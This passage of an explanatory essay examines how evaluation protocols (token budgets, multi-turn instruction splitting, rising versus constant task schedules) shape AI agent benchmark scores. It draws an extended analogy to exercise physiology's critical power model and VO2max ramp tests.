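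Early stopping can't explain every failure. A list of moves that is only cut short should contain no wrong moves, but Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error at around move 100 with ten disks and before move 50 with twelve. To keep each answer short, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves, then prompted it again from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at about eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested up to eight disks with a 30,000-token limit, which no answer reached.

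Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and several succeeded with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics and gives no exact rates. Writing the program is also a different task from carrying out its 32,767 moves step by step. Shojaee and colleagues had tried giving models the algorithm in the prompt, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same point. Both findings suggest that the models had the correct rule but failed to apply it hundreds of times without error.

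On that reading, the Tower of Hanoi series tests endurance more than the ability to solve harder problems. As Lawsen points out, each move needs the same small amount of computation however many disks there are. A constant chance of error per move would make the success rate fall gradually and appear to collapse as disks are added, as in the last column of the table. But Claude made errors earlier with twelve disks than with ten, which doesn't fit a constant error rate, so the larger puzzles must also have been harder per move.

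Lawsen was also right about River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat for three, no solution exists for six or more pairs, and Shojaee and colleagues counted those cases as failures. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four and five pairs and a boat for three. Ranking the puzzles by number of pairs therefore put them in the wrong order of difficulty. The follow-up covers one model with ten trials per setting, and every result in this dispute comes from models available by 2025.

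### The same task, whole or in pieces

Benchmarks usually put the whole task in one message, but chatbot users often start with a vague request and add details later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this difference matters. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each one into pieces. For instance, a word problem about a boy making snowballs becomes an opening question about when he will be ready, followed by separate messages that give his speed, his target and the melting rate.

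A small model, GPT-4o mini, plays the user and reveals at most one piece per turn. The model under test may ask a question, discuss the problem or attempt an answer, and the software grades each attempt. The conversation ends at the first correct answer or when the pieces run out.

Laban and colleagues compared three conditions. In FULL, the model gets the original instruction. In CONCAT, it gets all the pieces at once as a bulleted list. In SHARDED, it gets them one at a time. CONCAT is the crucial control, because splitting and rewording an instruction could lose information. If a model does well on FULL and CONCAT but poorly on SHARDED, the rewording can't be to blame. GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100 show the pattern:

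| Task | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table in words | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Arithmetic word problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summary of about 20 documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across 15 models, with ten simulated conversations per instruction and condition, scores were on average 39% lower in SHARDED than in FULL. CONCAT scores were 95.1% of FULL scores. Laban and colleagues read several hundred conversations by hand and found that errors by the simulated user or the grading software had hurt the tested model in fewer than 2%. The scoring rule favoured SHARDED, where a model could submit several graded answers, so the drop would probably have been larger if only one answer per conversation had been graded.

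Models could still do most of the tasks when the instructions came in pieces, but much less dependably. For each instruction, the researchers defined *aptitude* as the 90th-percentile score across ten runs and *unreliability* as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average between FULL and SHARDED, while unreliability rose by 112%. A pass@10 score would have hidden most of this effect, since it measures only whether any run succeeds.

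Revealing a task in pieces seems to matter more than the number of pieces. In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions and two models, the researchers split each task into two to eight pieces, and performance was already much less reliable with two. They attribute the failures to models answering too early, guessing the missing facts, and then building on those answers after the facts arrive.

Another condition, RECAP, tests this explanation. It adds a final message to the SHARDED conversation that repeats every piece, so the model has the same information as in CONCAT, plus the earlier conversation in its context. On the four tasks with right or wrong answers, GPT-4o scored 90.9 in CONCAT and 76.6 in RECAP, and GPT-4o mini scored 84.4 and 66.5. The earlier conversation therefore lowered their scores by about 14 and 18 points, even though RECAP restated all the information and gave credit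 for any earlier correct answer.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the order of the pieces could be illogical, for example when a message changes a variable that no earlier message has defined. Such a conversation would confuse anyone, and the loss would then reflect a badly posed problem. The paper puts the pieces in a natural order to remove this confound.

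Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, repeated the experiment on 750 questions that require combining several facts, and also presented the pieces of each question in a logical order. They tested ten models, among them GPT-5.6 Luna, with and without software that looks up relevant passages. Without the software, the average score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, fell from 23.0 to 19.0 out of 100 when the question came in pieces, a loss of 17%. With the software, the loss was 11.7% if it searched with everything the user had said so far, and 16.3% if it searched with only the latest message. These losses are smaller than the original 39%, but they occurred even with the pieces in a logical order. The tasks and the scoring also differ, so we can't tell from these figures how much the order contributed.

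Laban's own team did a more direct repeat on newer models. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the team ran the same six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, a modest improvement for a period in which other scores rose steeply. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks.

Training can reduce the loss much further. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained a model to keep a short running memory instead of rereading the whole conversation, and it became more accurate on mathematics problems delivered in pieces. It also beat models trained on the full history when it was given the full history. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that a model can learn to close most of the gap by imitating its own answers to complete instructions,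 but cautions that the original test has only about 100 instructions per task. If such training becomes common, scores on complete instructions will predict performance in conversation better than they do now.

### A small budget read off a long run

In November 2024, METR published RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks for comparing agents with human experts. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored about twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Testing at only one of these time limits would have hidden the reversal.

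The finding about agents in this result is out of date. Agents in 2024 soon stopped benefiting from extra time, but all ten models in AISI's capture-the-flag tests were still improving at 50 million tokens. The old crossing point is therefore weak evidence of where current agents would fall behind people, or whether they still would.

RE-Bench also illustrates a problem in how evaluators construct such curves. Its human experts worked in eight-hour attempts, so neither the two-hour nor the 32-hour human figure comes from people who had planned for that amount of time. METR took the best of several attempts for the 32-hour figure. McFadyen and colleagues do something similar in the other direction when they take the results for every smaller budget from runs with a cap of up to 100 million tokens.

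Let $S_B(b)$ be the chance that an agent working under a budget of $B$ tokens has solved the task after $b$ of them. Reading a smaller budget off a long run rests on the truncated-run assumption that

$$S_B(b) = S_b(b) \quad \text{for all } b \le B.$$

If the agent never learns its cap and the rest of the protocol stays the same, this holds because nothing in the first $b$ tokens depends on the cap. It can fail when the agent knows its cap, or when the scaffold makes the agent answer before reaching the cap.

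*When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026) tests agents that answer questions by searching a stored memory. The researchers ran some queries with a limit of two steps and later reran them with a limit of six, then scored both sets as if the agent had been allowed two searches. For the model Qwen3-8B, wrong answers within two searches fell from 38.5% to 9.6%, but the share of runs that went over two searches rose from zero to 37.7%. If all the other runs gave a right answer in time, the share of right answers within two searches fell from about 62% to 53%, even though accuracy over the whole run rose slightly. Estimating the two-search score from the longer runs would therefore have understated it by about 9 points, because the model kept searching where a tighter limit would have made it answer.

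The same paper scores its main results by applying limits of two, three and five searches to one set of finished runs. The reason it gives is that telling the agent a different limit each time would also change its behaviour. That is a good reason if the aim is to count the runs that met each limit, but the results don't show how an agent would perform if it knew the limit.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested how knowing its budget affects an agent. The agent, built on the small open model Qwen3-Coder, had to repair faulty Python functions. After each attempt, it learned how many hidden tests the program had passed. The researchers set a cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts, and compared five conditions on the same 136 tasks with four runs each. One condition was a placebo, a sentence of similar length that says only that the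 task is one item in a batch of automated evaluations.

| Cap enforced | Extra sentence in the prompt | Tasks solved | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| No | States a budget of 1,532 tokens | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Yes | None | 53.5% | 630 |
| Yes | Placebo | 60.7% | 602 |
| Yes | States a budget of 1,532 tokens | 57.9% | 609 |

The cap lowered scores by 20 points. Telling the agent about it made no clear difference compared with the placebo (−2.8 points, 95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7). With a tighter cap, enough for one attempt, telling the agent seemed to lower scores slightly (−4.2 points, −8.1 to −0.2). A running count of the remaining tokens didn't help either.

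Cutting off a longer run would give roughly the same score as the capped run with no extra sentence. That capped run solved 53.5% of tasks, while the agent that knew its cap solved 57.9%, so the score from a cut-off run would be 4.4 points too low. But adding a sentence unrelated to budgets raised the score even more, so knowledge of the budget can't explain the difference. Many prompt comparisons lack such a control, and some of the gains they report may come merely from adding a sentence.

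This model hardly adjusted to its budget. When the prompt stated a budget of 1,532 tokens and nothing enforced it, the average run used six times that amount, and 22% of runs reached the hidden safety limit of 40,000. The truncated-run assumption may hold here because the agent ignores stated budgets. The agent also had little to plan, since it wrote a complete program at every turn and had no files to explore. A stronger agent with a budget of millions of tokens has many more choices about how to use them.

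Results for such agents are mixed. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that web-search agents given a running account of their remaining budget changed strategy depending on how much was left, and did better with fewer resources. In *ContextBudget* (2026), budget figures alone didn't help an ordinary search agent, but they did help one that had learned to compress its history to fit the budget. Knowing the budget therefore seems to help only an agent that can act on it.

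Agents may also misjudge the resources they need to finish a task. *BAGEN* (2026) finds that they tend to underestimate them, and that skill at making these estimates is separate from skill at the task. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens to deliver a solution, and many ran out. Some of them improved substantially when the researchers stopped enforcing the limit. Other agents submitted poor work with tokens left.

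A model can also learn a token budget in training. *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a fixed allowance of 4,000 tokens. On competition mathematics, a cap of 8,000 tokens cut off 1% of its answers, compared with 95% for the version without this training. As the paper's title indicates, the trained model gains less from extra compute. Such a model would act as though its budget were small whatever the evaluator allowed, so its capability curve would flatten early.

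*Racing the Clock* (2026), a study of agents that search a building for objects, avoids the assumption by running separate episodes for each budget. This costs more, but most of the expense comes from the largest budgets. If most runs use their full allowance, adding the same number of runs at 1 million tokens raises the cost of a set at 10 million by only about a tenth. An evaluator could therefore cheaply rerun the low end of a curve with agents that know their cap, and publish both sets of results where they differ.

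### What a clean comparison needs

To find out whether a rising schedule and a constant one measure the same ability, an evaluator would have to give the same agent the same tasks under both. Suppose there are three blocks of tasks, and the score on block $i$ in position $k$ of a single long run is

$$y_{ik} = a - \delta_i - \lambda(k-1),$$

where $a$ is the score on the easiest block in a fresh run, $\delta_i$ is the extra difficulty of block $i$, and $\lambda$ is the loss from each earlier block in the agent's history. With invented values of $a = 90$, $\lambda = 10$ and difficulties of 0, 15 and 30 points:

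| Schedule | Easy block | Medium block | Hard block |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run: easy, medium, hard | 90 | 65 | 40 |
| One run: medium, hard, easy | 70 | 75 | 50 |
| One run: hard, easy, medium | 80 | 55 | 60 |
| A fresh run for each block | 90 | 75 | 60 |

In the rising order, the score falls 50 points from easy to hard. The difference in difficulty accounts for 30 of those points, and the long history accounts for the other 20. The first row alone cannot separate the two effects, because the hard block always comes last. Changing the order separates them, and the fresh runs confirm the result.

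A clean test therefore needs the same items in every condition, a random order, and a comparison of fresh with carried-over context. Random orders are better than the three rotations in the table because those rotations never put the medium block directly after the hard one. An agent that has just spent an hour failing may have more clutter in its context than one that has just succeeded, and the simple formula does not account for this.

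Each task's token budget also has to be the same in both designs. If 30 tasks in one run share 60 million tokens, the agent can use fewer on easy tasks and more on hard ones, and its advantage over separate runs with 2 million each would come from the pooling. The budget should count only output tokens, so that rereading a long history doesn't use it up.

Unfinished runs need the same treatment in every condition. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), a smaller model's average score fell when it had a longer budget. The average included only completed runs, and the longer budget added weaker runs that had previously failed to finish. When the comparison included only settings with at least three completed runs at every budget, the fall disappeared (0.81 with the short budget and 0.82 with the long one).

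None of the experiments on rising schedules described so far meets all these conditions.

| Study | Same items in each condition | Random order | Fresh and carried-over context | Matched tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues | Yes | No, the simulated user picks the next piece | Yes, CONCAT against RECAP | No |
| Handa and Azad | Yes | No, a fixed logical order | Yes, with the same two conditions | No |
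| Nabi and colleagues | Yes | Does not apply, every task has its own run | Fresh only | Same cap in the capped conditions |
| McFadyen and colleagues | Yes, the same runs at every budget | Does not apply | Fresh only | Read off one set of runs |

A study that meets all four may exist elsewhere, but one would be easy to assemble from existing materials. An evaluator could take 30 tasks of known difficulty, run each one in a fresh session, and then run all 30 in a single trajectory, in order of increasing difficulty for some runs and in a new random order for each of the others. Software agents suit this design because every run can start from an identical copy with no memory of earlier runs.

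The main difficulty with a sustained design is the number of long runs it needs. Thirty tasks in one trajectory share one history, so an early mistake can affect all the later tasks. Five such runs therefore give closer to five independent observations than 150.

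## What exercise testing shows and how far it carries over to AI models

Exercise physiologists have long compared rising and constant schedules on the same people, often in random order. A cyclist can ride a stationary bike to exhaustion at constant power one day and at steadily rising power another. The bike records watts both times, so the two tests share a scale. AI evaluators have no such scale, because task difficulty has no physical unit and human working time is only a rough substitute.

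The field's best-known measure came from a mixture of the two designs. *Lessons from history for V̇O2max and the V̇O2 plateau, part 1* (Robergs, O'Malley and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the British physiologist A. V. Hill, who in 1923 and 1924 measured people in separate bouts of exercise, each harder than the last. He proposed that the body's rate of oxygen uptake eventually stops rising. Physiologists call this ceiling *maximal oxygen uptake*, or VO₂max. Continuous tests, in which the load rises without a break, spread after 1960, when electronic gas analysers made nearly instant readings possible (Yoon, Kravitz and Robergs, 2007, *V̇O2max, Protocol Duration, and the V̇O2 Plateau*).

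An incremental test now usually takes one session of around ten minutes and measures VO₂max and *peak power*, the highest power the rider reaches. A set of constant-load tests takes several visits and measures how long the rider lasts at each power.

### The critical power model

In 1965 Monod and Scherrer proposed that the total work a person does before exhaustion rises in a straight line with the time the effort lasts. Morton (1994), in *Critical power test for ramp exercise*, starts from this relation:

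$$P\,T = W' + CP \cdot T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = \frac{W'}{P - CP}.$$

Here $P$ is the constant power and $T$ is the time to exhaustion. The *critical power*, $CP$, is the highest power the rider could in theory hold indefinitely. $W'$ ("W prime") is the fixed amount of work the rider can do above $CP$. A watt is one joule per second, so a rider with $CP = 250$ W and $W' = 20$ kJ lasts 400 seconds at 300 W and 200 seconds at 350 W.

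*Benefits and limitations of a new hydraulic performance model* (Weigend, Gray and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of the model with two water tanks. An endless tank feeds a small one through a pipe that carries at most $CP$, and the flow from a tap on the small tank represents the rider's power output. While the rider stays below $CP$, the pipe keeps the small tank full. Above $CP$, the small tank drains at a rate equal to the difference between the rider's power and $CP$, and the rider is exhausted when it is empty. If the rider drops below $CP$ before then, the tank refills.

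### From constant power to a ramp

The same two numbers predict how a ramp test ends. Suppose power starts at zero and rises by $S$ watts every second. The rider reaches $CP$ after $CP/S$ seconds, with the store still full. From then on, the excess over $CP$ grows steadily from zero to $P_{\text{peak}} - CP$, which takes $(P_{\text{peak}} - CP)/S$ seconds. The work that comes out of the store is the area of a triangle with that height and that base:

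$$W' = \frac{1}{2}\,(P_{\text{peak}} - CP)\cdot\frac{P_{\text{peak}} - CP}{S} = \frac{(P_{\text{peak}} - CP)^2}{2S}.$$

Solving for the peak power gives

$$P_{\text{peak}} = CP + \sqrt{2W'S}.$$

A faster ramp therefore produces a higher peak from the same rider. If the ramp is four times as fast, the part of the peak above $CP$ doubles. For the rider with 250 W and 20 kJ:

| Ramp (W per minute) | Peak power | Length of the test | Time above critical power | Time the fresh rider could hold that peak |
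|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 332 W | 33 min | 8.2 min | 4.1 min |
| 25 | 379 W | 15 min | 5.2 min | 2.6 min |
| 50 | 433 W | 8.7 min | 3.7 min | 1.8 min |

The rider spends the same 20 kJ above 250 W in all three tests. Spread over an hour, those 20 kJ add only 5.6 W, so under the model, the rider can sustain about 256 W for an hour. A coach who took the fastest ramp's peak as the power the rider could hold for an hour would overstate that power by 69%.

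### What the model leaves out

Even 256 W is probably too high. Morton collected several studies in which people tried to ride at their estimated critical power. In one, 11 of 14 could not last an hour, and the average time was 33 minutes. In two others, 6 of 8 and 13 of 14 could not last 30 minutes. Luttikholt and Jones (2022), in *Effect of protocol on peak power output in continuous incremental cycle exercise*, put the valid range of the model at about 2 to 15 minutes. In longer efforts, the power people can sustain keeps falling gradually, while the formula levels off at $CP$.

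The model assumes that aerobic energy never runs out but arrives at a limited rate, that the store is limited in size but can be drawn on at any rate, and that exhaustion comes only when the store is empty. Weigend and colleagues note that all of these assumptions are, strictly speaking, physiologically wrong, although the model still predicts performance usefully. *A 3-parameter critical power model* relaxes the assumptions about the draw rate and exhaustion by adding a maximum power for a fresh rider. The power available then shrinks with the store, so a rider can fail before the store is empty. Recovery also varies, since Chorley found that the store refills more slowly after repeated maximal efforts.

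*The constant work rate critical power protocol overestimates ramp incremental exercise performance* (Black, Jones and colleagues, 2016) used 51 ramp tests by 30 people to check whether constant-load rides predict how long a rider lasts in a ramp. Black and colleagues estimated each rider's $CP$ and $W'$ from three to five constant-load rides and put the values into the ramp formula. The formula predicted an average of 751 seconds to exhaustion, but the riders lasted 729. This 3% error is small, but it is about five times the usual variation when a rider repeats the ramp. Black and colleagues suspect that riders can't use all of $W'$ in a ramp because the power required near the end is already more than they can produce.

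Morton had hoped that ramps would correct the overestimate of critical power. When he fitted the ramp formula to published data on ten men, their average $CP$ was 161 W, well below the values other researchers had found in other young men with constant-load tests. In *Ramp and constant power trials produce equivalent critical power estimates*, Morton, Green and colleagues later had ten men do both kinds of test, eight rides each in random order over three weeks. The two methods gave equivalent values of $CP$, which suggests the earlier gap came mostly from comparing different people. According to Black and colleagues, $W'$ tended to be about 18% lower in the ramps, though the difference was not quite statistically significant ($P = 0.07$).

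### How far the results depend on the protocol

Adami, Sivieri and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of step duration in incremental ramp protocols on peak power*, gave 16 moderately active men six incremental tests in random order. Power rose in steps of 25 W, each lasting from 15 seconds to 3 minutes depending on the test. The fourth column below shows the ramp formula's values, using the $CP$ and $W'$ that the researchers fitted to the group's results.

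| Step length | Ramp (W per minute) | Measured peak power | Peak power from the fitted formula | VO₂max (litres per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 100 | 428 W | 432 W | 3.48 |
| 30 s | 50 | 366 W | 363 W | 3.55 |
| 60 s | 25 | 320 W | 315 W | 3.54 |
| 90 s | 17 | 297 W | 293 W | 3.56 |
| 120 s | 12.5 | 282 W | 281 W | 3.56 |
| 180 s | 8 | 258 W | 265 W | 3.50 |

Peak power was 66% higher in the fastest test than in the slowest, but VO₂max differed by less than 3%, which was within the noise. A seventh test, which used separate five-minute bouts with rest between them, much like Hill's design, gave a VO₂max of 3.55 litres per minute. The fast ramps, slow ramps and separate bouts therefore gave essentially the same VO₂max, whereas estimates of the same man's fitness based on peak power would have varied widely between tests.

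Adami and colleagues concluded that peak power depends only on the average slope of the ramp. Their experiment couldn't fully establish this, because every step was 25 W, so a longer step always meant a gentler slope. Luttikholt and Jones varied both the size and the length of the steps in a mathematical model. They assumed that each step uses up a share of the rider's endurance equal to the step's length divided by the longest time the rider could hold that power. For example, three minutes at a power the rider could hold for 30 minutes uses up 10%. The test ends when the shares add up to 100%.

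Luttikholt and Jones applied the model to 36 test designs, with steps of 10 to 50 W lasting 1 to 5 minutes. The predicted peak power differed by 102 to 130 W between the extreme designs, depending on how quickly a rider tires. Steps of 25 W every minute gave a peak about 14 W higher than steps of 50 W every two minutes, although power rises at the same average rate in both, but this gap is only a prediction. Where they could compare the model with published measurements, from seven studies of male cyclists and other men, its average error was about 2 W for a rider of medium endurance.

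A coach can also use the model to convert results from one test to another. A cyclist who reaches 400 W with steps of 20 W every minute should reach about 355 W with steps of 25 W every three minutes, give or take 4 W. The conversion works because the predicted gap between two tests varies by only about 10% in either direction between riders who tire quickly and riders who tire slowly.

VO₂max is less stable than it appears in the table. Yoon and colleagues had eight men and eight women, all fairly fit, ride ramp tests designed to last about 5, 8, 12 and 16 minutes. Peak power differed significantly between every pair of durations. The women's VO₂max did not change, but the men's was highest in the 8-minute test, about 4% lower in the 5-minute test and about 8% lower in the 16-minute test. Yoon and colleagues attributed the difference between men and women to fitness and recommended tests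 of 8 to 10 minutes.

The exercise machine matters more. Beltz, Gibson and colleagues (2016) report in *Graded Exercise Testing Protocols for the Determination of VO2max* that treadmill tests can give values up to 20% higher than bike tests, because running uses more muscle. VO₂max is therefore stable for a given kind of exercise, but a laboratory that switched from bikes to treadmills would see its athletes' scores rise even if their fitness had not changed.

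### Plateaus and tests that run backwards

Physiologists often accept a VO₂max value as real only if oxygen uptake levels off while the load is still rising. Robergs and colleagues traced this expectation to research from before 1961 and found the evidence for it weak. In the three studies with valid methods, 8 of 16 people showed a plateau. Whether a plateau appears also depends on the test. Yoon and colleagues counted a plateau when oxygen uptake had almost stopped rising in the last 30 seconds. By that definition, 2 of 16 people reached a plateau in the 5-minute test, and 9 of the same 16 did in the 8-minute test.

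Many laboratories therefore add a *verification bout*. After a rest, the athlete exercises at a constant load just above the highest load reached in the ramp. If oxygen uptake doesn't exceed the earlier value, the laboratory accepts that value as the maximum.

Beltrami and colleagues doubted that this was enough. They split 26 athletes into two groups matched for VO₂max and tested them on a treadmill. One group did an ordinary incremental test with a verification bout, and on another day started at the verification speed while the researchers slowed the treadmill in steps. This group's VO₂max was 63.9 mL per kilogram per minute in the decremental test, 4.4% higher than the 61.2 in the incremental one. *Incremental and decremental cardiopulmonary exercise testing protocols produce similar maximum oxygen uptake* gives the reasoning behind the design, which is that a test that gets easier may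 cause less stress in advance and loosen whatever control the brain has over when to stop.

The runners then repeated the ordinary incremental test and scored 63.6, almost as high as in the falling test, although they ran no longer than the first time. So the falling schedule can't be the whole explanation for the higher scores. The control group did three incremental tests, and its results hardly changed. Beltrami and colleagues could not explain why the runners' incremental score rose after the falling test.

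Attempts to repeat the result have mostly failed. *Incremental and decremental cardiopulmonary exercise testing protocols produce similar maximum oxygen uptake* tested 19 runners and rowers, who had a practice run of the falling test. Their maximum oxygen uptake averaged 61.3 in the rising test and 61.1 in the falling one. The typical error between one person's repeated tests was 2.4, about as large as Beltrami's gain, so a study of this size could miss a small effect but would probably have detected one of 4%. *The decremental protocol as an alternative protocol to measure maximal oxygen consumption* also found no difference in 19 runners and triathletes. *Conventional testing produces submaximal values for oxygen uptake in elite runners* supports the effect, reporting higher values in nine elite athletes, but they all did the tests in the same order.

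Self-paced tests have also given mixed results. *Is the VO2max that we measure really maximal?* describes an experiment in which people chose their own power to match a set level of effort in each two-minute stage. Their VO₂max was about 8% higher than in a conventional test. *Comparison of physiological responses*, a study of cyclists, reports that other researchers found the gain in younger people but not in older ones.

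The table puts these results side by side, roughly from the most protocol-dependent to the least.

| Measurement | Change in protocol | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| People who show a plateau | 8-minute test instead of 5 | 9 of 16 instead of 2 |
| Peak power | 15-second steps instead of 3-minute steps | 66% higher |
| VO₂max | Treadmill instead of bike | Up to 20% higher |
| $W'$ | Ramps instead of constant power | About 18% lower, possibly by chance |
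| VO₂max | 16-minute test instead of 8 | About 8% lower in fit men, no change in women |
| Breathing threshold, as a share of VO₂max | Tests of 5 to 16 minutes | About 76% in all of them |
| Critical power | Ramps instead of constant power | No clear difference |

Peak power varies so much because it combines a rate that the rider can sustain with a store of energy that the rider can use only once, and how much the store adds depends on the ramp. Critical power separates the two, but estimating it takes several tests and a formula. Physiologists had to calculate most of the stable quantities in this field from a set of measurements, rather than take them from the level at which someone gave up.

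### What an agent carries from one task to the next

None of these exercise studies discusses AI, so applying them to AI models is an argument by analogy. The analogy is weakest for the most specific part of the critical power model, its store of energy. A rider's body changes during the test, whereas a language model's weights stay the same throughout a run. An agent carries only its context, any files and any changes to its environment from task to task.

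An agent's context doesn't behave like a rider's $W'$. Rest restores $W'$, but an agent that waits an hour resumes with exactly the same context. A scaffold can clear that context in a moment, which raised scores in the label-budget experiments but can also delete something the agent needs. A long history can also improve an agent's performance, whereas using half of $W'$ never makes a rider stronger within a test. For example, what an agent learns about a program while repairing ten faults can help it repair the eleventh.

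Evaluators can also reset and copy an agent, which physiologists can't do with a person. Adami and colleagues left at least 72 hours between tests, needed up to a month for each man's seven rides, and asked the men not to change their training during that time. Evaluators can start every condition from an identical copy of an agent on the same afternoon. They can also stop a long run after task 20, copy its context into fifty agents, and give all of them task 21. The share that fails is a direct estimate of the chance of failure at that point in the run.

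Because an AI system can be copied, a test result also implies something different about its use. A cyclist who has just failed at 400 W can't make nine more fresh attempts that morning, but a company can run ten agents at once and keep the best result. Fatigue in a single run therefore limits an AI system only when the work has to stay in one run, for example because each step depends on the last.

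In one situation, the ramp formula carries over almost unchanged. Suppose an agent works through a ladder of tasks in one run with a shared budget of $B$ output tokens, and each task needs $s$ more tokens than the one before. The first $n$ tasks use about $sn^2/2$ tokens, so the largest task that the agent can finish needs about

$$\sqrt{2Bs}$$

tokens. This is Morton's result with $CP = 0$, because nothing refills the budget. With 200,000 tokens and steps of 1,000, the agent finishes 19 tasks, and the largest takes 19,000 tokens. With steps of 4,000, it finishes only 9, but the largest takes 36,000. An evaluator who reported the hardest task completed would rate the same agent nearly twice as high on the steeper ladder. Giving each task its own budget removes the effect.

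### Practices that carry over and practices that don't

Luttikholt and Jones always attach the size and length of the steps to the symbol for peak power, so a peak power labelled 25/3 comes from steps of 25 W every three minutes. AI evaluators could easily do the same, for instance by writing "62% (10 million tokens, ReAct, one submission)" instead of "62%".

Verification bouts carry over too, because they check the plateau with a different kind of test. Raising the token cap on the same agent only extends the ramp, and if the agent stops because it judges the task complete, its score will stay flat. Handing its work to a fresh agent, or switching scaffolds, is closer to a verification bout. The dispute over Beltrami's result suggests that even a confirmed plateau may be a few percent too low. In AI the error can be much larger, as the label-budget experiments showed.

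Black and colleagues could check their model because they used two test designs. The constant-load rides predicted the ramp result with a 3% error, which showed that the model was missing something about the ramp. AI evaluators would get the same kind of check by giving an agent the same tasks in fresh runs and in one long run.

Exercise testing's rest days and recommended test length of 8 to 10 minutes have no counterpart in AI. The difficulty of converting scores between protocols matters more. Conversion works for riders because they respond to a change of protocol in nearly the same way, but models don't. In Starace's GAIA runs, the same change of scaffold lowered one model's score and raised another's, so no single table could convert scores between the two scaffolds for every model.

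The precision of exercise tests doesn't carry over to AI evaluations either. A rider who repeats a ramp test typically gets a result within about 0.5% of the first, so Black and colleagues could detect an error of 3%. METR's time horizons are far noisier. With that much noise, an AI evaluator who tried the two-design comparison would detect only a very large effect of the schedule.

### Fair comparisons between people and models

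When evaluators compare a model's score with a human one, a difference in protocol can look like a difference in ability. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, applies a distinction from cognitive science. *Competence* is what a system knows or can do, and *performance* is what it shows under particular conditions. A person or a machine may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the test keeps it from showing that ability. Firestone argues that researchers should make comparisons "species-fair" by matching the constraints on humans and machines, and he draws his examples from image recognition.

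The distinction explains why the same man can record peak powers of 258 W and 428 W. But a developer could also use it to blame any failure on the test. The claim that a test held down a score is only useful if somebody names the constraint, removes it, and shows that the score rises.

In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, Lampinen (2022) compared people and language models under more similar conditions. Earlier research had found that people handled sentences with clauses nested inside one another more reliably than models did, but the people had received instructions and training, while the models saw the test sentences without any preparation. Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with much less material than the human training, and the models then outperformed the people. His reanalysis of the human data also suggested that people may have done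 no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

Exercise laboratories treat practice as part of the protocol. Yoon and colleagues gave every rider a familiarisation test before the four measured tests and used its result to set the ramps. METR's trial runs on development tasks are only a partial equivalent, because the model itself learns nothing from them unless the evaluator puts worked examples in its prompt, as Lampinen did.

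## How far a protocol effect carries over between models, tasks and budgets

AI evaluators would save a lot of money if they could convert scores between protocols as exercise laboratories do. Suppose that raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million adds 12 points to one model's score. An evaluator who has tested a second model only at the low cap might then report

$$\hat s_m(b') = s_m(b) + \Delta,$$

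where $s_m(b)$ is the second model's score at the low cap $b$, $b'$ is the high cap, and $\Delta$ is the 12 points borrowed from the first model. This works only if both models gain the same amount. The same condition applies when $\Delta$ comes from other tasks or from another range of budgets.

### Two models under a doubled token limit

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ran a joint exercise to learn how settings affect tests of AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the cybersecurity part. Three of the participating bodies tested two open-source models, which the report calls Model E and Model F, on 40 hacking tasks from Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode. Each model attempted every task ten times with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The testers then changed one setting at a time,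 and one change was to double the token limit.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Failed Cybench runs that reached the limit | about 81% | 19% |
| Runs that repeated the same action at least three times in a row | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Runs in which the agent's reasoning barely changed from one step to the next | 55.3% | 3.6% |
| Failed runs in which the agent gave up | under 10% | about 40% |

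Model E solved only about 10% of its Cybench runs with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Doubling the limit hardly changed the score, because Model E used the extra tokens to repeat itself. From the runs at 2.5 million tokens alone, its score without a limit could have been anywhere from 10% to about 83%, since any run that reached the limit might have succeeded with more tokens.

Model F solved about 8%, and by the same reasoning a higher limit could have raised that to 25% at most. It usually failed because it gave up long before reaching the limit. The testers had no Cybench results for Model F at 5 million tokens, but a higher limit can't help an agent that stops well below the old one. A scaffold that hands the work to a fresh agent might help, as it did in the label-budget experiments. Model E's near-zero gain is therefore no guide to how much Model F would gain from better elicitation.

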